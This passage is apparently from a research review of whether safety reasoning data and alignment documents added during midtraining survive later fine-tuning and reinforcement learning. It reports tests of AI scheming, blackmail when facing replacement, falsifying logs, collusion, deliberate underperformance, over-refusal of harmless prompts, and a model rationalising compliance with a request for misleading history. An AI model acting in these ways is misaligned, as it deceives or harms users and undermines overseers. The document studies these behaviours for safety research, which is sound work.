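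Each prompt came with its label, a document of relevant facts, an analysis of the consequences of answering and a reference answer. The base model wrote its own document and trace with these notes in its context. It therefore generated the wording of the training text, but the notes supplied the judgement about what to refuse and much of the reasoning behind it.

The document has seven fields. The table condenses what the base model wrote for an ordinary prompt and a harmful one.

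| Field | "Recommend three practices for reducing food waste" | "How do I give someone bruises?" |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recommend three strategies for a household | The user wants to bruise someone and uses a fictional pretext |
| Core goal | Give practical advice on meals, storage and leftovers | Provide information that makes physical harm easier |
| Relevant knowledge | Planning meals prevents impulse buys that spoil | Blunt force ruptures small blood vessels; without consent, this is battery or assault |
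| Key constraints | The advice must suit a household | Such guidance is illegal, and the fictional framing doesn't change the harm |
| Possible consequences | Lower grocery bills and less landfill | An easier path to assaulting a real person |
| Best feasible path | Outline three specific practices | Decline, and offer help with stage make-up or a medical question |
| Verification | Compare with advice from public agencies | Check that the answer gives no usable guidance and offers an alternative |

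The document about bruises describes a fictional pretext and argues against it, though the prompt contains none. Under the instructions, the core goal for a harmful prompt should also have been a clear refusal, but the model wrote down the user's goal. The model seems to have reproduced a standard pattern for jailbreaks without checking whether the request was a jailbreak.

The model then used the document to write a trace, usually a single paragraph, that considers the user's intent, then the relevant facts and the consequences of answering. For the prompt about bruises, the trace leads to a refusal and an offer to help resolve conflict. In the trace for food waste, the model identifies a request for practical advice, recalls the three practices and notes that the answer could not be misused. Even the ordinary examples therefore teach the model to check for harm, which affects how to interpret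 the later tests.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged every candidate. To pass, a trace had to identify the intent and consequences correctly, use the supplied facts accurately and reach an appropriate answer. The researchers kept the best passing candidate that scored at least 4 out of 5 for quality. If none qualified, they gave the base model up to three more rounds with the judge's feedback. About 92 per cent of the candidate traces passed the judge's checks, compared with 61 per cent of the documents on the first attempt.

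For the 4-billion-parameter model, this produced about 182,000 traces and 185,000 documents. One pass over them took roughly 1,010 updates and nine hours on four GPUs. Each trace came with one of 20 versions of a system prompt, so the model wouldn't depend on a single phrasing.

### What remained after general-only fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues measured attack success on nine safety benchmarks, with up to 300 prompts from each. Their main averages exclude WildJailbreak and BeaverTails because some of the midtraining prompts come from the same collections. GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses, and three other language models agreed with it on about 98 per cent of a sample of 500.

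Midtraining alone reduced average attack success by 72 to 81 per cent. It also raised capability scores, from 29.8 to 58.6 in the smallest model. Some of that gain probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form, because the midtraining data contains 182,000 requests with answers and so also works as instruction tuning. The smallest base model already solved 67 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems but scored 23.7 per cent on HellaSwag, a four-option test where guessing would give 25.

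The next stage was SFT on 9,000 examples with no safety prompts. Zhao and colleagues tried traces from each model itself and traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also compared their data with two other early safety collections, the data from *Safety Pretraining* and the alignment documents of Tice and colleagues.

| Average attack success rate (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
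| Base model, no SFT | 30.4 | 34.1 | 25.4 |
| Midtrained model, no SFT | 8.4 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| *After general-only SFT:* | | | |
| Base model, its own traces | 26.3 | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| Base model, Claude's traces | 37.3 | 29.1 | 20.4 |
| *Safety Pretraining* data | 37.1 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
| Tice and colleagues' data | 28.0 | 14.5 | 18.0 |
| Midtrained model, its own traces | 11.2 | 7.6 | 5.1 |

The midtrained models lost very little safety during SFT, from 2.8 percentage points in the smallest to 0.2 in the largest. Their lead over the base models shrank much more, because the base models also became safer. With self-written traces in both cases, the lead fell from 22.0 to 15.1 points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 27.5 to 6.0 in the 4-billion one and from 20.5 to 6.5 in the 8-billion one. The two larger models therefore kept less than a third of the advantage they had gained from early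 data.

Surprisingly, SFT can make a base model safer without a single harmful prompt. One likely reason is that the system prompt for SFT still included instructions to analyse the user's intent and consider the consequences of the response, even though the user prompts were general. The tests used the same system prompt. A finished model's trace on a question about a *Star Wars* film, for example, includes a remark that sharing the line does no harm. Claude's instructions for general prompts covered only analysis of the problem, relevant knowledge and a strategy, and the base models fine-tuned on its traces ended up far less safe. However, checking harmless requests for possible harm can't be the whole explanation, because midtraining on safe prompts alone didn't make the 4-billion-parameter model safer.

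If general-only SFT reinforced the habit of checking for harm, it was an easy test of whether that habit lasts. Fine-tuning both models on Claude's traces is a stricter test and, unlike fine-tuning on self-written traces, gives them identical SFT data. Averaged over mixtures with all, half and no safety prompts, attack success after this SFT was 20.8 per cent for the smallest base model and 11.9 per cent for its midtrained counterpart, 26.2 and 9.4 per cent for the middle size, and 12.6 and 6.7 per cent for the largest. This is the study's best evidence that midtraining makes a difference that later SFT doesn't remove.

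The comparison with the other two early datasets is less informative because neither was designed to teach the short deliberation that Zhao and colleagues trained and then prompted for in the tests. The models trained on those datasets also went through SFT on traces from a model with the new safety midtraining, so their later training did not reflect their own way of reasoning.

The excluded benchmarks also affect the comparison at 4 billion parameters. After general-only SFT on its own traces, the base model complied with 4.7 per cent of WildJailbreak's requests and the midtrained model with 22.3 per cent. Including all nine benchmarks reduces the midtrained model's lead from 6.0 to 2.7 points.

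### GRPO on general prompts

Zhao and colleagues ran RL on the base and midtrained models, at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, without SFT first. They compared two sets of 5,000 prompts, one made up half of safety prompts and the other containing none. Qwen3-32B scored each response on a five-point scale, for safety and helpfulness on safety prompts and for task performance alone on general prompts.

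Each run made one pass over its prompts, with eight responses per prompt and a peak learning rate of 1e-6. The batch settings imply one prompt per update, or about 5,000 updates and 40,000 responses per run. The paper lists no KL penalty and doesn't mention repeating runs with different random seeds. A language model grades the responses, which are mostly open-ended, instead of the usual check on a mathematical answer or a program. If the prompts follow the general SFT mixture, only about an eighth are mathematics problems.

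When the RL included safety prompts, the midtrained 4-billion-parameter model finished 5.9 points ahead of the base model in safety and 4.0 ahead in capability. Removing the safety prompts lowered the base model's final safety by 13.2 points and the midtrained model's by 1.4. The smaller models showed the same pattern.

These two drops are easy to misread. They compare the ends of two different RL runs, so they don't measure how much safety either model lost during RL. They do imply the size of the final gap under general-only RL:

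$$5.9 + 13.2 - 1.4 = 17.7 \text{ points}$$

Before RL, midtraining made a difference of 27.5 points. If the RL results use the same average, roughly two thirds of that difference survived RL, a larger share than survived general-only SFT on self-written traces in the same model.

General-only RL also seems to have done little to undermine safety. The base model began with an attack success rate of 34.1 per cent and finished 17.7 points above the midtrained model. It could have ended less safe than it started only if the midtrained model's rate had risen from 6.6 to more than 16.4 per cent, which doesn't fit the paper's account that the midtrained model retained its safety. So the base model probably became safer during general-only RL. If so, the experiment can't show that aligned traces withstand RL that damages safety.

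The results can also test the third view, that early data works by making later alignment training more effective. If RL with safety prompts counts as the alignment training, the interaction defined earlier is

$$I = 5.9 - 17.7 = -11.8 \text{ points}$$

The third view predicts a large positive value. Here, midtraining helped more when the later stage contained no safety training, so the two stages partly substituted for each other. However, the midtrained model's attack success rate was already close to zero, so more safety training could barely lower it, and harder tests might give a different result.

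Random variation in the test prompts is too small to explain the main result. At an attack success rate of about 7 per cent, it amounts to a little over half a point in the seven-benchmark average, which could explain part of a 1.4-point difference but not a 13.2-point one. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry, since each condition seems to have had only one run.

### What the comparison with a base model leaves open

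When RL began, the base model in this experiment had seen neither the safety examples nor 182,000 answered requests in the right layout. Not having seen the layout could matter a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that GRPO alone brought a model to 35.0 per cent accuracy, while SFT on eight corrupted examples that preserved the form of the reasoning, followed by GRPO, brought it to 69.3 per cent. That work measured capability, so it is indirect evidence, but it shows how much a model's familiarity with the expected form can affect the outcome of RL.

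In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues midtrained the 4-billion-parameter model on safe prompts alone, which taught it the same layout without the refusals. Putting that model through general-only GRPO as a control would have isolated the effect of the safety examples.

A second control would be a model made equally safe through ordinary SFT just before RL. Without it, the experiment shows only that a model with safety training stays safer than one that never had any, not that safety learned from traces in midtraining lasts longer than safety learned later. The comparison with later training matters more to a developer choosing when to add such traces.

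The RL run was also small, at 5,000 general prompts. Olmo 3's reasoning model trained on about 21 times as many, and its reasoning can run to thousands of words. Zhao and colleagues asked for traces of 150 to 400 words and allowed 512 tokens for the trace and answer together when testing. When traces are that short, RL puts little pressure on the model to drop a sentence about harm. The paper describes GRPO as fully converged, but a score that levels off on this run is weak evidence about what would happen in a long run on difficult mathematics or agent tasks.

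The evidence that midtraining's effect persists through SFT and RL comes from only two Qwen models. Qwen3's developers may already have put reasoning traces into its pretraining data, which would make it easier for the base models to write and learn from such text. Midtraining also reduced attack success in Llama 3.2 models, from 31.3 to 10.1 per cent at 1 billion parameters and from 41.4 to 5.9 per cent at 3 billion, so the initial effect isn't limited to Qwen. But the Llama models did not go through SFT or RL.

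All the safety tests measure refusal of harmful requests. None involves an agent that could cheat on its task, such as the one repairing the date parser, or checks whether a trace gives the real reasons for an answer. The study also doesn't count how many traces still include reasoning about consequences after RL, so the safe behaviour could have lasted without that style of reasoning.

The printed examples suggest why behaviour and style need separate measurements. One test prompt is a request for an article claiming that fewer than a million people died in the Great Leap Forward, the Chinese economic campaign that led to a famine. After SFT, a 4-billion-parameter model without midtraining wrote in its trace that 15 to 45 million had died, then produced an article suggesting a figure near one million. When asked for a misleading history of the Syrian civil war, the same model identified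 the problem but treated "downplaying" as acceptable because it wasn't outright denial. The midtrained model refused both requests.

The second trace resembles the rationalisations that Yong and Bach found after reasoning training. Ren and colleagues report that the rate of such rationalisation closely tracked attack success across successive checkpoints of models trained on long traces. Counting rationalising phrases before and after general-only RL would be an easy way to check whether midtraining prevents the model from producing rationalisations that lead it to comply.

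### The same traces under two training procedures

One of the paper's ablations seems to show that aligned traces work far better in midtraining than in SFT. This result is for the 4-billion-parameter model, and the midtraining data contained traces but no documents.

| Training | Average attack success, seven benchmarks | WildJailbreak | Average, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reasoning SFT | 22.8% | 73.3% | 27.9% |
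| SFT on the midtraining traces | 22.8% | 3.3% | 20.1% |
| Midtraining on the same traces | 7.5% | 28.7% | 9.6% |
| Midtraining, then SFT | 5.4% | 0.7% | 5.3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the training stage as well as the data. But the second and third models started from the same base model and learned from the same traces, with no other training before or after, so timing can't explain the difference between them. That difference must come from how the training was done, or from chance.

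The paper's midtraining and SFT procedures differ in several settings. Midtraining computes the loss on every token, including the user's request, while SFT computes it only on the response. Midtraining packs several examples into each 3,072-token sequence and makes one pass over the data, while SFT keeps examples separate and makes three passes. If direct SFT used the full collection with the paper's standard settings, it took about 8,500 updates, compared with 540 for midtraining, at the same peak learning rate. That many updates on repeated text could have harmed the model.

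The SFT model's attack success rate of 22.8 per cent looks anomalous. The same base model reached 10.8 per cent after SFT on only 9,000 of its own traces, half of them for safety prompts, and it is hard to see why about 20 times as many self-written traces should leave it less safe. The row for standard reasoning SFT also matches the results for the model trained on Claude's traces, which was much less safe than the model trained on its own traces. Midtraining's apparent advantage over SFT falls from 15.3 points to 3.3 when it is compared with the 10.8 per cent result instead.

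Direct SFT also had a large benefit that is not visible in the averages. It reduced compliance on WildJailbreak from 73.3 to 3.3 per cent, a better result than midtraining alone, but the main average shows no change because it excludes that benchmark. On JailbreakHub, another collection of disguised requests, direct SFT made the model slightly worse, raising compliance from 39.8 to 44.8 per cent. The model may have learned to recognise the jailbreaks in its training data without learning a more general caution.

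### Which parts of the data matter

Adding the documents to the traces made little difference. Averaged over the three SFT mixtures, attack success was 9.2 per cent with documents and 9.9 per cent without them in the smallest model, 5.9 and 5.5 in the middle one, and 3.9 and 4.2 in the largest. This is useful evidence for aligned traces in particular, since most other work on early alignment data uses documents alone.

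Removing any of three parts of the reasoning made the 4-billion-parameter model less safe overall. Across all nine benchmarks, attack success rose from 8.0 per cent to 12.3 per cent without the discussion of consequences, 10.7 per cent without the analysis of intent, and 9.0 per cent without the relevant knowledge. The increase was greatest on disguised requests. On JailbreakHub, for example, removing the discussion of consequences raised compliance from 10.0 to 30.4 per cent. On BeaverTails and AIR-Bench, however, removing any of the three parts made the model safer.

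Removing knowledge or consequences also lowered average capability by more than ten points, with most of the loss on multiple-choice tests. Without consequences, the score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, dropped from 87.7 to 47.3 per cent, while scores on school and competition mathematics barely changed. Zhao and colleagues take the overall loss as evidence that safety and general tasks share a reasoning structure. However, trouble giving answers in the expected format could produce the same pattern, much as Olmo's stray chat markers did.

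The share of unsafe prompts in the midtraining data affected both the model's safety and its willingness to answer. Zhao and colleagues varied that share while keeping the amount of data fixed, again using the 4-billion-parameter model before SFT. Attack success here is the average across three benchmarks. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark that the model refused.

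| Unsafe prompts in midtraining | Attack success | Over-refusal | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.6% | 1.1% | 80.2 |
| 25% | 8.5% | 9.7% | 81.6 |
| 50% | 9.0% | 19.4% | 79.9 |
| 75% | 4.7% | 34.9% | 79.8 |
| 100% | 0.0% | 88.0% | 45.0 |

On the same three benchmarks, the original base model's rate averaged about 42 per cent, so reasoning about harmless requests gave no protection by itself. A quarter of the data produced most of the safety gain, and larger shares mainly made the model refuse more harmless requests.

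Even the chosen mixture raised over-refusal from about one harmless prompt in a hundred to one in ten. The paper measures over-refusal only in this experiment, which stops before SFT and RL. Any refusal lowers the attack success rate, so part of what survived GRPO could be a general reluctance to answer. The midtrained models' high capability scores rule out extreme reluctance, but those tests contain few questions that sound dangerous.

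Zhao and colleagues repeated the midtraining with traces and documents written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the base model. The change had little effect at first and more later, measured over all nine safety benchmarks.

| Writer of the midtraining text | Stage | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | Before SFT | 8.8% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| The base model | After general-only SFT | 12.5% | 9.4% | 6.3% |
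| Claude | Before SFT | 12.6% | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| Claude | After general-only SFT | 26.9% | 14.9% | 14.4% |

Safety learned from Claude's text eroded much faster during SFT. In the largest model, attack success rose by 7.9 points, compared with 1.0 after midtraining on self-written text. A model may retain reasoning better when it is worded the way the model already writes, because later training on its own responses then uses similar language. Differences in the SFT traces could also have contributed. The models that learned from Claude have no matching GRPO run, so it is unknown whether RL would widen the gap.

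### Other experiments without a safety reward

No independent group appears to have repeated this October 2026 experiment. Most other studies start with models that acquired safe behaviour another way. Several suggest that the persistence might be due as much to RL as to midtraining.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* concludes that RL with verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without degrading safety. One possible reason is that RL tends to reach a solution close to the starting model, as Shenfeld and colleagues found. If that holds for refusals, safety taught by ordinary SFT could survive general-only GRPO just as well as safety taught in midtraining.

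*Retaining by Doing* (2025) uses a design that could help answer this question. It trains models with either GRPO or SFT on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown arithmetic, then tests for forgetting on datasets that include two for safety. One version of SFT uses the model's own correct responses, and another uses responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. This helps separate the effect of RL from the effect of training on self-written text, which, according to the paper, accounts for much of the protection against forgetting. Repeating the design with two equally safe models, one seeded with safety reasoning in midtraining and the other in SFT, would provide the control missing from Zhao and colleagues' study.

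Longer or more intensive reasoning training may do more damage to seeded safety reasoning. Yong and Bach found a near-total loss of refusals in reasoning models, but as far as is known, those models had no aligned traces in midtraining. The finding therefore shows how strong an effect seeded models might face, but not whether they would lose their refusals too.

A developer can also use safety training to make safe behaviour harder to dislodge later. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changes the RL that teaches safety so that the safety reward stays high when later training changes the model. It tests the trained models with SFT on general instructions or mathematics, and with RL on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts for training helpfulness. On Mistral and Qwen models, the method preserved more of the safety reward during fine-tuning on Alpaca. If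 this later intervention protects refusals as well as midtraining does, a developer would have less reason to seed them early.

Two other experiments apply RL without an alignment reward to midtrained models, though neither tests safety traces. In the charter experiment of Baines and colleagues, most of the gain from midtraining survived GRPO when the model wrote out its reasoning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) tested coding ability after midtraining and full SFT. The midtrained model led by 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, before RL and by 2.6 points after 20 steps of GRPO. Because this was a single short run, the paper claims only that the advantage survived the start of RL.

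## Does the effect reach realistic behaviour after large-scale reasoning RL?

Twenty steps of GRPO on coding tasks, or one pass over 5,000 general prompts, is very little compared with the RL behind a commercial reasoning model. Only one published test comes close to that scale. OpenAI trained a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, on documents about how AIs behave, then put it through reasoning RL. Afterwards, the documents still affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about similar situations. In open-ended chat, whether the AIs in the documents had behaved well or badly mostly didn't matter, and on agentic tasks the documents made no clear difference.

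The documents were written in the third person, so the test is only indirect evidence about aligned traces. OpenAI took the documents from an earlier study of much smaller models. That study shows the effect the same kind of data can have without reasoning RL.

### Pretraining on accounts of good and bad AIs

The earlier study, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment: a model trained on many accounts of AIs deceiving people will predict that an AI assistant deceives people, and will act that way when told that it is one. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model had the ordinary data. For another, a keyword filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents and removed most text about AI. Others had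 the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and acted either well or badly.

The main test has 4,174 questions, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind per question for these. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

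All the models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO, and both stages included safety examples. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns are for the article questions, first with no system prompt and then with one that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Documents added | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO, with prompt |
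|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| None, AI text filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned, last billion tokens | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned, last billion tokens | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

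Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. When training included the aligned documents throughout, the aligned model's lead over the ordinary model was 35.5 points before post-training and 21.7 points afterwards without a system prompt, so 61 per cent of the lead remained. The aligned model itself got slightly worse. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples in post-training covered misuse and toxic language, not deception or power-seeking.

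Documents added late in training had a larger immediate effect, but post-training removed more of it. In the last condition, the researchers trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. This brought misaligned choices close to zero with less than a tenth of the documents used in the full run, but only 45 per cent of the advantage survived post-training. When the documents appeared only in midtraining, 28 per cent survived. The size of an effect just before post-training poorly predicts how much of it will remain, though each condition had only one training run.

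Tice and colleagues also tested whether further training would make the models drift back towards their original tendencies, an effect that some earlier research had predicted and called alignment elasticity. They fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python problems, with no safety content. The models generally stayed at the rates they had reached after post-training. A draft of the paper had reported a clear drift back after about 120 million tokens, but this disappeared when the team used more data and a slightly different mixture. The aligned model therefore kept its advantage, but there is no sign that early data pulls a model back to good behaviour after later training has moved it away.

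None of the pretraining mixtures consistently helped against harmful fine-tuning. After training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four main models gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. This agrees with the charter experiment, where a few conflicting examples overrode early documents.

Olmo 3 7B, a comparison model, was trained on about ten times as much text and, as far as is known, no such documents. Without a system prompt, it made misaligned choices on 15.2 per cent of the article questions, close to the best aligned model's 13.2 per cent. A stronger model with ordinary training may therefore have less to gain from the documents, at least on this test.

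The study didn't include RL with verifiable rewards, and its models were too weak for agentic tests. OpenAI's experiment covers both.

### Three models through OpenAI's reasoning pipeline

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak et al., March 2026) compares three versions of a pretrained model. The first was midtrained on 230,000 aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and the second on the same number of misaligned documents, with no other data mixed in for either. The third had no midtraining. All three then went through SFT and RL with verifiable rewards on mathematics, code and reasoning questions.

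None of the three versions had any safety training, so no later stage could directly create or restore the behaviour. This makes the test well suited to checking whether the effect of early data survives an outcome reward. All three performed as expected for their size on science questions and competitive programming, with no significant differences, so ability is unlikely to explain any gap in alignment.

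The researchers then tested the models in settings progressively less like the documents. In every test, the model reasoned before it answered or acted.

| Type of test | Aligned against misaligned documents | Either kind against no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues | Aligned documents better | Aligned better, misaligned worse |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five; each kind ahead on one | Equal or better on all seven |
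| Agentic tests | No consistent difference | No significant difference on average |

On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the order that self-fulfilling misalignment predicts. The gap was smaller than the roughly 15 points that OpenAI cites from the earlier work, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often than the models in that work did. The gap was smaller still on the textbook questions, which are slightly less similar to the documents.

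One chat test used real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that the researchers had selected because they tended to provoke deception. Another checked compliance with OpenAI's published Model Spec. Others covered sabotage of oversight, questions about the model's goals, and difficult tradeoffs involving human welfare. Training on the aligned documents gave better results than training on the misaligned ones only in a blackmail scenario, where the model faced replacement. On the welfare test, training on the misaligned documents gave better results.

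The agentic tests most resembled the problem of the coding agent and its date parser. One group set programming problems with impossible requirements, such as a running time that no program could achieve, so a model could pass only by cheating. Another group, from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, measured covert rule-breaking and deliberate underperformance. The model trained on aligned documents did best on two of these tests, which involved colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, and worst on one that required checking a long document. The three models' average scores across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

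### Why misaligned documents could help

Self-fulfilling misalignment can explain the multiple-choice results but not the chat results. If a model simply imitates the AIs it has read about, training on misaligned documents should make it behave worse. On every chat test, though, the model trained on them did at least as well as the model with no documents, and it did substantially better on the welfare and blackmail tests.

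OpenAI tentatively suggests that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient. A story in which an AI falsifies a log and one in which it refuses both convey what falsifying a log is, why an AI might be tempted to do it and why people object. A model that has learned these concepts may need less RL to acquire good tendencies. This explanation resembles the third view, except that the moral of the story would hardly matter.

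The effect of the subject can be separated from the effect of the moral with some simple arithmetic. Let $m_0$, $m_A$ and $m_M$ be the rates of misaligned choices with no added documents, aligned documents and misaligned documents. Then

$$\text{topic effect} = m_0 - \frac{m_A+m_M}{2}, \qquad \text{content effect} = \frac{m_M-m_A}{2}$$

The topic effect is the average benefit of reading about the subject, whether the examples are good or bad, and the content effect is half the difference in benefit between good and bad examples. Salience predicts a positive topic effect, while imitation predicts a positive content effect. OpenAI's multiple-choice results show a content effect, its chat results show a topic effect with little consistent content effect, and its agentic results show neither.

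The same calculation on the results of Tice and colleagues, using the article questions and no system prompt after post-training, gives these values in percentage points:

| When the documents were added | Topic effect, before → after post-training | Content effect, before → after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 14.7 → 14.9 | 20.8 → 6.9 |
| Midtraining only | 8.1 → 0.5 | 30.6 → 10.2 |
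| Last billion tokens | 7.5 → 4.5 | 36.3 → 15.3 |

Post-training removed more than half of the content effect in every case. When the documents were included throughout training, the topic effect survived intact, and the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. When the documents were added late, the topic effect was small after post-training, and the misaligned documents did lasting harm. OpenAI also added its documents late but still found a topic effect in chat, so adding them late doesn't rule out a topic effect. The two teams used different tests and different later training, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

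A positive topic effect doesn't prove salience, because the formula assumes that good and bad examples have equally strong and opposite effects. The web already contains many stories about dangerous AIs, so more of them might change the model little, while good examples are rarer and could teach it more. That difference alone would produce a positive topic effect, but it wouldn't explain why misaligned documents sometimes leave a model better behaved than no documents do.

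The filtered model provides some support for salience. It was trained on almost no text about AI, and post-training barely changed its rate of misaligned choices (30.9 per cent before, 30.8 per cent after), while the rate for the model trained with misaligned documents throughout fell by 24 points. However, that model started from a much higher rate, and the filtered model still did slightly better than the ordinary one in the end, so lack of knowledge about misbehaviour was not harmful overall.

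O'Brien and colleagues also separated topic from content in their experiments with an invented marker for unsafe behaviour. They tried versions of their documents in which the marker had a harmless effect instead, such as making an AI relate every question to baking. After SFT on harmful advice, the documents about unsafe behaviour reduced further harmful advice by 31.5 points on average, compared with 9.3 for the harmless versions. On tests of broader misalignment, the reductions were 20.3 and 13.3 points. Content therefore mattered most on the tests closest to the fine-tuning data, which is similar to what OpenAI found.

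But when the same group used RL (GRPO) to reward harmful advice, the harmless documents failed to stop misalignment from spreading, and only a mixture covering several kinds of unsafe behaviour worked in every run. The models in this experiment didn't write reasoning traces, and the reward directly encouraged harm, so OpenAI's RL may work differently. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that exposure to a subject is enough, regardless of the documents' content.

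The chat gains may also have come from the models learning to recognise when they are being tested, which would be less encouraging. Both kinds of documents describe AIs in situations that resemble safety tests, so both could have taught this. A model that recognises the blackmail scenario as a test may decline to blackmail for that reason alone. OpenAI lists this as a possibility to control for. Comparing the models on tests they can't distinguish from normal use would help, and the conversations from real ChatGPT users come closest to this. The two midtrained models did not differ much on those conversations, and OpenAI doesn't single out that test as one with a substantial gain over the baseline.

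It is also unclear why the models' scores improved during RL on every chat test except blackmail, since the training contained only mathematics, code and reasoning questions and had no safety reward. The models may simply have become better at working out what a prompt asked of them. RL in this experiment did not cause the general loss of safe behaviour that some other reasoning training has caused.

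### Distance from the training data, and what RL has to do with it

OpenAI emphasises that the documents' effect fades as the tests become less like the documents, and that outside the multiple-choice questions, additional RL affected alignment more than the choice of documents did. It concludes that the documents didn't meaningfully improve the model's alignment, but calls the experiments preliminary and remains interested in other versions of the method.

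Cameron Tice, who led the earlier study, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same results. He emphasises that the effect on behaviour close to the training data survived a large amount of RL, and that the documents improved behaviour in chat, especially early in RL, without reducing capability. He also points to gains on some of the scheming tests, particularly those the documents targeted more directly. His team made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, so he expects that better documents could improve agents' behaviour considerably more.

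They mainly disagree about whether the failure on agentic tests is a limit of this dataset or of the method. Tice accepts that the gains didn't extend across the scheming tests, and that descriptions of behaviour may not readily carry over to agents. He also agrees that most of the effect probably comes from salience rather than from the model adopting the character in the documents.

OpenAI found a clear difference between the three models on the multiple-choice questions after reasoning post-training, though it was smaller than in the earlier study. OpenAI's introduction makes the negative result sound broader than this, saying that the effects near the training data tend to disappear after such training. Baines and colleagues repeat that claim in their review of the evidence.

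More RL can change alignment scores much more than early documents do without erasing the documents' effect. Suppose RL raises a model's alignment score from 60 to 80 with early documents and from 55 to 75 without them. RL adds 20 points in both cases, four times the effect of the documents, but the model trained on the documents still scores 5 points higher.

If the documents show no effect on agentic tasks after RL, RL may have removed the effect, or the documents may never have produced one. A base model can't reliably use tools or complete long tasks, so it is hard to measure whether the documents had changed how it acts as an agent before reasoning training began. If RL removed the effect, a developer might change the reward or add a stronger penalty for divergence, but if the effect never existed, the developer would need different early data.

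Results from the smaller models give some reason to suspect the second explanation. Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of fiction with admirable AI characters, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero an AI companion. Before any post-training, these collections reduced misaligned choices much less than the main midtraining collection did, though they were similar in size or larger. The researchers think the main documents may have worked so well because they resembled the test. On a separate personality test, the main documents had little effect on broad traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences in darker traits such as manipulativeness. Their effect was therefore narrow even without reasoning RL.

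The distance between training documents and tests can also help reconcile the larger experiments. Zhao and colleagues tested refusals after midtraining on similar data, which contained tens of thousands of harmful requests, and most of the advantage in refusals survived a short RL run. But Kutasov and colleagues used broader documents that greatly reduced blackmail without targeting it, so distance can't fully explain the results.

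A document about an AI that refuses to cheat on a test matches the date parser case in subject but not in form. The coding agent also has to notice the conflict for itself. A multiple-choice question states the two actions and makes their significance fairly obvious, so a model may be able to choose well just by knowing which answer is approved. In the date parser case, the shortcut appears as an ordinary line of code several steps into a task, and no one asks whether it is right.

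### How strong the negative result is

The amount of data may have been too small, as OpenAI acknowledges. In Tice and colleagues' main experiments, synthetic documents made up about 1 per cent of the text. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, which would be about 0.006 per cent if its model had been pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, as Olmo 3 was. But OpenAI's tokens came undiluted at the end of pretraining, which increases their influence. Li and colleagues also reduced agentic misalignment sharply with only 41 million tokens of documents, though they then fine-tuned on demonstrations of the same spec. It therefore isn't clear that more text of a similar kind would solve the problem.

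Another limitation is that OpenAI ran each of its three conditions only once. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated their RL runs with different random seeds, the point at which misalignment began to spread varied widely. For most of their midtraining mixtures, it spread in at least one run. OpenAI's experiment was very different, but small differences between its runs, such as the advantage of misaligned documents on one test, could be partly chance. The lack of a consistent pattern across many agentic tests is stronger evidence than the score on any one of them.

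The experiment also doesn't fully test the third view, because the models had no alignment training before or after RL. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of midtraining. That was sensible for testing persistence, but commercial models receive safety training.

In later work, OpenAI rewarded good conduct directly during RL. It added a small amount of data on beneficial traits to a mixture of mostly standard RL data, and compared the result with models trained from the same starting point with the same amount of RL compute. OpenAI reports that the improvement generalised beyond the traits in the data, without earlier training on synthetic documents. This gives developers an alternative that doesn't depend on the effects of early data surviving RL. The experiment didn't compare the two methods, though, so it doesn't show that synthetic documents are useless.

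### Aligned traces at this scale

OpenAI says it hasn't tried demonstrations of reasoning about compliance with a spec, among other kinds of data. These would be close to aligned traces, and there are reasons to expect them to work better than OpenAI's documents in some ways and worse in others.

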